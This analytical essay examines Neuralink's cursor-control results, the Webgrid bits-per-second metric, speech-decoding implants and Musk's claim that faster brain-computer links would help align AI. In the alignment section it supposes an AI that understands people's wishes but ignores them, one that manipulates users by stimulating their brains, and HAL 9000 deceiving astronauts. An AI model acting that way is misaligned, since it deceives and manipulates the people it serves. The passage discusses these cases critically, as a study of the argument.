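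Neuralink changed the implant's algorithm to send this measure along with the detected spikes. Seo credits this change with most of the recovery (2:42 in the transcript). Neuralink's May 2024 account lists two further changes, better translation of the signals into movement and a better user interface. On its chart, Arbaugh's best daily score rises from about 4 bits per second to 8, drops to about 2 and climbs back to around 8. The company has not separated the effects of the three changes. Practice must have helped too. Arbaugh sometimes played Webgrid from two until six in the morning, and Chapman names his determination as one of the main reasons for his scores.

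Arbaugh's recovery is easier to explain if control grows with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, as both Chapman and Hahn and colleagues report. Each halving of the number of electrodes then reduces control by the same amount. Falling to 15 per cent is slightly less than three halvings, a loss that better software could plausibly make up. But each electrode responds to particular movements, so losing electrodes can remove the signal for a whole gesture. This would explain why Arbaugh regained his speed but not his finger clicks.

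Parts of the interface compensate for imprecise cursor control. The app finds small targets on the screen, such as the cross that closes a tab, and enlarges a target's clickable area when the cursor's motion suggests that Arbaugh is aiming for it. Scrolling took about a month to get right. Arbaugh wanted to read manga, but any jitter in the decoder shook the whole page. Neuralink built a scroll bar that the cursor latches onto. Pushing up or down then moves the page with some momentum, as on a phone.

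### What 8.5 bits per second means

In Webgrid, one square in a grid lights up and the player selects it as fast as possible. Chapman credits the scoring method to Krishna Shenoy of Stanford University, whose group set it out in *Performance considerations for general-purpose typing BCIs, including the handwriting BCI* (Shenoy, Willett and colleagues, 2021). *webgrid eval*, a project that tests AI models on the game, checked the version Neuralink uses against the code of the company's page:

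bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) ÷ seconds

N is the number of squares. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* explains that the formula subtracts one from N because the original method treats the grid as a keyboard with a delete key. Each miss cancels a hit, and a negative result counts as zero. One AI model that hit four targets and missed three in about a minute scored 0.16.

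The transcript's example is a grid of 35 by 35, or 1,225 squares, so each net correct selection is worth log₂(1,224), or 10.26 bits. A score of 8.5 bits per second requires 8.5 ÷ 10.26 = 0.83 net correct selections a second, or about one every 1.2 seconds. If Arbaugh was selecting by resting the cursor on each square for 0.3 seconds, as he did after the retraction, the resting took up a quarter of that time.

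| Grid | Bits per net selection | Net selections a minute for a score of 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 5.1 | 99 |
| 16 × 16 | 8.0 | 64 |
| 35 × 35 | 10.3 | 50 |
| 100 × 100 | 13.3 | 38 |

A finer grid gives more credit per selection but has smaller targets. Players can raise their score by finding the grid that suits them, and Chapman suspects that some would do better with 10,000 squares. Two scores are strictly comparable only if the grid and the method of clicking were the same. Neuralink's *Play Webgrid* adds that the number of click types affects the score.

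Seo says the previous human record was 4.6, which makes 8.5 "almost double". Neuralink's May 2024 account gives 4.6 as the record Arbaugh set in his first research session. Chapman puts the record before Neuralink at 4.2 to 4.6, depending on the paper and how one reads it. The discrepancy matters little because 8.5 is about 1.8 to 2 times any of these figures.

How Arbaugh compares with someone using a mouse depends on the person. The median Neuralink employee scores about 10, so Arbaugh had reached 85 per cent of that speed. Chapman's record is 17, or about 100 selections a minute, which is twice Arbaugh's rate.

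The score also leaves out much of what makes a computer useful, since the game in its simplest form has no dragging, scrolling or right-clicking. A best score doesn't measure how tiring the session was or how long calibration took. Bits per second in Webgrid don't convert directly into writing speed, either. If each selection were a letter, fifty selections a minute would be about ten words a minute.

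### Cursor speeds since the episode

Arbaugh had already beaten 8.5 by the time the episode came out. ElonX reports that in July 2024 Neuralink announced a score of 9.51, which he had set on the 133rd day after surgery. Neuralink says that on his first day, Alex, the second participant, beat the best score from any other company's or laboratory's device. The eighth participant reached 10.39, according to *webgrid eval*. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports Neuralink's statement that several participants had passed the 8-to-10 range of able-bodied mouse users, including Nick, who did so within a week. These are Neuralink's own reports of its best results, but they come from several people, so Arbaugh's talent and dedication can't be the whole explanation.

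Published results from other groups are lower. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* reports a maximum of 4.15 on a Webgrid task with 255 targets. That roughly equals the human record before Neuralink, and the electrodes rest on the brain's surface without entering the cortex. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.90 for a man whose four arrays are in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. He nevertheless used the cursor for an average of about two hours a day and calibrated it in a few minutes or less.

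*Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for Paradromics' implant, which Paradromics' *Think Fast* calls more than 20 times faster than Neuralink's first reported performance. The researchers played tones to sheep and calculated how much the recorded signals revealed about the tones. This measures how much information the electrodes can pick up, whereas Webgrid measures how much a person can deliberately express by moving a cursor, which no one has done at 200 bits per second.

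For writing, it helps to decode finger movements instead of steering a cursor. Mass General Brigham's *brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes a BrainGate study in which two participants typed on a standard keyboard layout by attempting finger movements. Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors* reports that one of them, a man with a spinal cord injury, typed 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. The average smartphone user types 36 words a minute.

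### Decoding speech

Speech is faster still. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, the earlier benchmark, a system decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but got 23.8 per cent of the words wrong. MacDougall praises later work at the University of California, Davis, that used a vocabulary of the same size. Its participant was a man in his forties with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, the paper on that work, reports 90.2 per cent accuracy on the second day of use, with less than two hours of training data in total, and 97.5 per cent more than eight months after surgery.

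Every 80 milliseconds, the current version of the Davis decoder estimates which speech sound the man is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words. Cursor decoding can't be improved this way, because each square in a grid is equally likely to be the target. The labelling problem is similar, though, because the researchers know which sentence they asked the man to say but can't hear when he attempts each sound. Chapman suggests that engineers who have trained speech recognition systems such as Siri might have the right skills for Neuralink's cursor problem.

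Card and colleagues followed the same man at home for almost two years. He used the system for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, kept a full-time job and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with about 160 in normal conversation. The decoder recalibrated itself in the background. In tests where he repeated set sentences, it got more than 99 per cent of words right. In daily life, he rated 53 per cent of sentences as entirely correct without any changes, corrected another 13 per cent and judged 26 per cent mostly correct. His ratings from daily life are the better guide to what a user would experience, and they are still remarkable for someone whose own speech others can hardly understand.

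Nature Asia (2026) points out that the study had only one participant and his carers needed training. The carers spent about 20 minutes a day connecting cables to his head and starting a cart of computers. A fully implanted device would remove most of that work, and two companies demonstrated speech with fully implanted devices in September 2026. Paradromics (2026) announced that its first participant had chosen her own words and talked to her grandchildren by telephone. Three days later, Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* that the second participant in Neuralink's speech trial, who has ALS, had produced a phrase by thought. According to Myle's *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, the system spoke the phrase in a copy of his voice from before his illness.

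## Musk's argument that faster communication would help align AI

Speech decoders aim to bring people with paralysis back to the pace of ordinary conversation. Elon Musk thinks that pace is itself too slow. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Neuralink's long-term aspiration is to improve "AI human symbiosis", a close working link between people and AI, by letting them communicate faster. He also thinks this might make AI safer. His reasons come up at several points in the first half hour of the interview, and together they make an argument in five steps:

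1. People put out very little information, less than one bit per second averaged over a day. An AI could communicate at terabits, or trillions of bits, per second.
2. For such an AI, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree". Even a benign AI would get bored waiting for a few words.
3. It is hard to serve something that communicates so little. One might want to make a plant happy, Musk says, "but it's not saying a lot". Slow output therefore weakens the link between "collective human will" and AI.
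4. More electrodes, and perhaps several implants per person, could raise human output by three to six orders of magnitude, a factor of a thousand to a million.
5. AI would then be easier to align with what people collectively want.

Musk says faster communication "may help with AI safety", but he wouldn't call it a panacea or a sure thing (0:30 in the transcript). When Fridman asks how to build a very powerful AI without hurting humanity, Musk answers that the most important thing is "adherence to truth" (0:54). He fears that a powerful AI trained to lie, even with good intentions, will reach insane conclusions. His example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had orders to take astronauts to a monolith without letting them know about it, and so brought them there dead. Faster communication wouldn't address this concern, which is about what developers train an AI to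 do.

Musk made a stronger claim in a November 2019 interview with Fridman. He said Neuralink was meant to address the existential risk from digital superintelligence, and that people who could not beat such a system should join it. By 2024 he described this as one idea that might help, and ranked it behind truthfulness.

Musk's argument also depends on AI having some reason to care what people want. Fridman asks what use humans would be to a superintelligent species, and Musk suggests they could be a "source of will". He describes the mind as layers, starting with the limbic system, which he says even reptiles have and which supplies drives such as the desire for sex and tasty food. The cortex, which thinks and plans, is much smarter but works largely to satisfy those drives. Musk says people are already cyborgs because their phones and computers form a third layer that serves the other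 two. In a benign future, AI would join that layer and try to make the human limbic system happy. Fridman objects that people also want power and want to relieve suffering. Musk replies that the desire for power is limbic too and that not everybody wants to relieve suffering, though he allows for higher goals such as understanding the universe.

This picture is too simple to prove much, but it fits poorly with the rest of the argument. Hunger is a very crude signal, yet it can keep the cortex busy for hours. If the limbic system really directs the cortex, then a slow, simple system can direct a smarter one, provided the smarter one already works on its behalf.

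Musk would start with people who have brain or spinal cord damage, because a new device always carries some risk and they have the most to gain. Neuralink's planned second product, Blindsight, would stimulate the visual cortex of people who cannot see. He would consider augmentation for healthy people only after thousands of people had used implants for years with minimal risk. For patients, though, he wants to go beyond normal performance ("while we're in there, why not?"), so that people with paralysis can communicate faster than anyone else.

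### How slow people are

Musk bases his figure of less than one bit per second on the fact that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in a day. A token is a word or part of a word, and his calculation counts each as one bit. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review of how fast people process information, gives a better figure of about five bits per word. It puts English at about one bit per letter, because readers can guess so many letters from the ones before, and assumes five letters per word.

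Mehl, Vazire and colleagues (2007), in *Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men?*, recorded university students and estimated that they spoke about 16,000 words a day. The average is then:

16,000 words × 5 bits ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 0.93 bits per second

Musk's conclusion barely holds on this estimate, because anyone who speaks and types more than 17,280 words a day averages more than one bit per second. Zheng and Meister also list a study of 17 languages that put the information rate of speech at 39 bits per second, and on that higher estimate the conclusion fails. Speaking 16,000 words at 160 words a minute takes 100 minutes, and 39 bits per second for 100 minutes averages 2.7 bits per second over the whole day.

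The daily average is the wrong number for Musk's purpose. It is low mainly because people are silent for most of the day, and an implant wouldn't give them more to say. The rate during speech is a better guide to how much the mouth might limit communication. By Zheng and Meister's method, that rate is 13 bits per second, about 14 times the daily average.

Next to a terabit per second, all these figures are tiny, and so are the speeds Musk hopes for:

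| Person's output per second | Compared with an AI at one terabit | Time to send what the AI sends in a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 100 billion times slower | About 3,200 years |
| 10,000 bits (three orders of magnitude more) | 100 million times slower | About 3 years |
| 1 megabit | 1 million times slower | 11.6 days |
| 10 megabits (six orders of magnitude more) | 100,000 times slower | 28 hours |

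An AI that gets bored waiting for a sentence would presumably also get bored waiting 28 hours. Musk could reply that the ratio doesn't matter as long as people can convey everything they need to. That argument is better, but he would have to drop the comparison with a tree, and it raises the question of how many bits people need.

### Whether the body or the brain sets the limit

An implant can speed up a healthy person only if their muscles are slowing them down. Zheng and Meister argue that muscles are not the main limit, because nearly all human behaviour runs at around 10 bits per second. An expert typist produces 10 bits per second at 120 words a minute. Their most telling example is blindfolded speedcubing, in which competitors study a Rubik's cube, then solve it blindfolded from memory. In one record of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. A cube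 has roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second, with little need for movement. Competitors spend about as long studying the cube as solving it, whereas studying should be much quicker if slow hands were the main limit.

Zheng and Meister call the sense of having far more to say than one can express "the Musk illusion". A person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and so feels able to have them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second. Meister told Scientific American that a telephone would do as well.

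Ten bits per second is a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's list goes up to 45 for reading and 50 for recognising objects. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle's response from the rival company Paradromics, puts perception and behaviour below 50. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could run much faster. These corrections allow for an implant a few times faster than speech, but they don't support deliberate communication at a megabit per second.

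Musk has a possible reply, though he makes the point for another purpose. He says much of what neurons do is compress concepts into a few syllables or keystrokes, which the other person must then unpack. If an implant could read the concept before the brain compressed it, communication would not be limited by the speed of speech or typing. Zheng and Meister can't rule this out, because they measure what people do. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) is sceptical of Musk's larger hopes but agrees that the size of any faster internal stream of plans or meanings is an open empirical question.

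Jiang nevertheless gives a good reason to doubt that reading such a stream would count as communication. The brain prepares many words and actions that the person then drops. An implant might detect all of them, but the person would still have to pick out and confirm the ones they meant, and would have more to confirm as the implant detected more. Musk sees some value in compression, because it forces people to decide what matters. He expects faster communication to be "far more verbose", so people could send a thousand times as many bits without conveying a thousand times as much meaning. He compares it to a phone app that takes up several megabytes to display "Hello world".

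More electrodes also seem unlikely to produce the increase Musk expects. The N1 already records 200 megabits of raw data per second, from which Arbaugh got 8.5 bits per second of cursor control. If speed were proportional to the logarithm of the number of electrodes, in line with what Chapman and Hahn and colleagues report, doubling the speed achieved with 1,024 electrodes would take about a million electrodes. Electrodes in other parts of the brain might help more because they would pick up different signals. Speech decoding shows that this can help, but its best long-term user still averages only about a third of the speed of normal conversation.

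### Whether an AI would follow what it hears

If an implant reached a megabit per second, an AI would know far more about what its user wanted, but it might not act on those wishes. A swindler, for example, may understand a victim's wishes perfectly. Better communication can prevent misunderstandings, so it would help an AI that was already trying to serve people, but it would not give an AI that aim.

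In well-known books on the dangers of advanced AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both doubt that implants are a route to safety. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that healthy people can get most of the same benefits from devices outside the body, with far less risk. He thinks the difficult part is making sense of information, which the brain would still have to do at its own pace. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell remarks that if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, they probably made a mistake earlier. He would instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want, and so have reason to ask, defer and let people switch them off.

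Russell's proposal is more compatible with Musk's idea than the remark suggests. Russell wants machines to learn people's preferences from their behaviour, and brain signals could be further evidence of those preferences. Jiang notes that better implants could detect error signals, attention and emotion. An AI might then learn that its user had spotted a mistake before the user put it into words. It would need only a few reliable signals, far short of a megabit, and training to respond to them. This seems a more promising way to defend Musk's conclusion than raw speed.

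A link to the brain could also make the alignment problem worse. Musk describes Neuralink as a "generalized input-output device", which generates electrical signals as well as reading them. If an AI's goal were to make the human limbic system happy, the easiest way might be to stimulate the brain directly, and people would then want whatever the AI made them want. The N1 can't do this yet. Seo says Neuralink has disabled stimulation in the hardware for the current study, and MacDougall says the company hasn't settled on a way to reach deep targets. But Neuralink intends to use stimulation, because restoring sight requires it.

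Faster communication also wouldn't make people's wishes "collective". An implant conveys what one person wants, and people who disagree about what AI should do won't agree just because they can each express their views faster. If only some people had implants, the AI would receive much more input from them than from everyone else.

By late 2026, AI agents could work for hours on a software task after reading a short instruction, and the result was often what the user wanted. A hundred-word instruction contains about 500 bits, or less than 0.02 bits per second over an eight-hour job. Jiang's account of conversation helps explain why so little can be enough, since a few words can convey a great deal to a listener who shares the speaker's background. Musk makes the same point about memes, which he says convey a whole idea to anyone who already has the template. The case for a faster channel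 weakens as agents get better at inferring what an instruction leaves out.

Musk could fairly answer that people should worry about how much the agent fills in, because it has made almost all the decisions. But faster output would not be the obvious remedy. A user who wants to know what an agent did for eight hours has to read and understand the record, and Zheng and Meister estimate that people read at 28 to 45 bits per second. Musk's argument is mainly about how fast people can express themselves, while someone supervising an agent is more likely to be short of time to check its work.

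### What Seo and MacDougall want from an implant

Seo shares Musk's optimism about speed, but on a smaller scale. He says nothing fundamental stops participants from reaching 15, 20 or even 100 bits per second, and that he would be jealous if they did (3:23 in the transcript). A rate of 100 bits per second would be ten times Zheng and Meister's limit, but only a ten-thousandth of Musk's megabit per second. Seo says he would "absolutely" have an implant himself, though "maybe not right now".

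He also sees "a real possibility" of eight billion people with implants (3:38), mostly for medical reasons. Tens or hundreds of millions of people have movement disorders or poor sight, and he thinks treatments for depression, anxiety or appetite could matter to nearly everyone. He expects a new way of using machines to follow these medical uses. He won't rule out mind reading but doubts that implants alone could make it possible.

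Seo uses the corpus callosum to suggest what joining two minds might require. This bundle of 200 to 300 million fibres connects the two halves of the brain, and people who have it normally feel like one person. The N1, by comparison, has about 1,000 electrodes. Seo says everything in this area is speculation.

MacDougall would get an implant tomorrow if safety were the only concern, but he says it has "no value proposition" for him yet because he can already use a mouse (4:39). He thinks decoding intended speech might change that for the average person, because keyboards are clunky and take a lot of training. He imagines silently asking for a Wikipedia article and hearing it through a bone-conducting headphone, which "starts to sound sort of like embedded super intelligence". This would need no more bits than ordinary speech, and much of its appeal is that nobody else would notice. But MacDougall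 isn't always cautious about speed, and he answers "Probably" when Fridman suggests that teenagers would reach hundreds of bits per second even with current technology.

### The forecasts so far

The episode contains several forecasts with dates, and most of the dates have now passed.

| Forecast | Due | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten participants (Musk) | End of 2024 | Three by January 2025, twelve by September 2025, about 30 by November 2026 |
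| 3,000 to 6,000 channels (Seo) | End of 2024 | No such implant publicly reported in a person |
| 16,000 channels (Seo) | End of 2025 | No such implant publicly reported in a person |
| A user outperforms a professional gamer (Musk) | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | No public demonstration |
| One megabit per second (Musk) | About mid-2029 | 10.39 bits per second for the eighth participant |

Musk made the first forecast conditional on regulators, and Neuralink reached ten participants within nine months of the deadline. The channel counts are further behind, though Seo said "hopefully" about the first target and "we want to" about the second. In June 2025 Neuralink presented a new schedule of 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and more than 25,000 in 2028, which moved the first target back by about two years. According to 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), an analysis of the company's prospects, the participant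 who steered a wheelchair in Neuralink's July 2026 video was still using an N1.

Musk expected the gamer to lose because an implant would let its user react faster. Chapman's longer-range forecast about e-sports covers more games and has not yet been settled.

The five years in Musk's forecast of a megabit per second have not yet passed, and he said only that "we might be" there by then. To get there from 8.5 bits per second, speeds would have to double about every three and a half months. At that pace, they would have reached about 2,000 bits per second by December 2026. The eighth participant's 10.39 is about a fifth higher than 8.5. The scores are close to those of people using a mouse, as one would expect if the brain sets the limit. Musk could fairly say that his forecast assumed many more electrodes, which participants have not yet received.

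At the June 2025 presentation, Musk repeated his figure of less than one bit per second for human output and was still talking of raising it to megabits and then gigabits. Neuralink planned to demonstrate integration with AI in 2028. In September 2025, Seo told an audience in Seoul that an otherwise healthy person might receive an implant in three or four years. He described talking to an AI model at the speed of thought and hearing its answers through earphones, which is close to what MacDougall had imagined.

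Arbaugh's implant gives him control of a cursor, though Vance writes that he would have AI "fused right into his brain" as part of what Silicon Valley calls the Merge. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists only medical studies: control of computers and robotic arms for people with quadriplegia, speech for people with severe difficulty speaking, and an upcoming trial for people with severe vision impairment.
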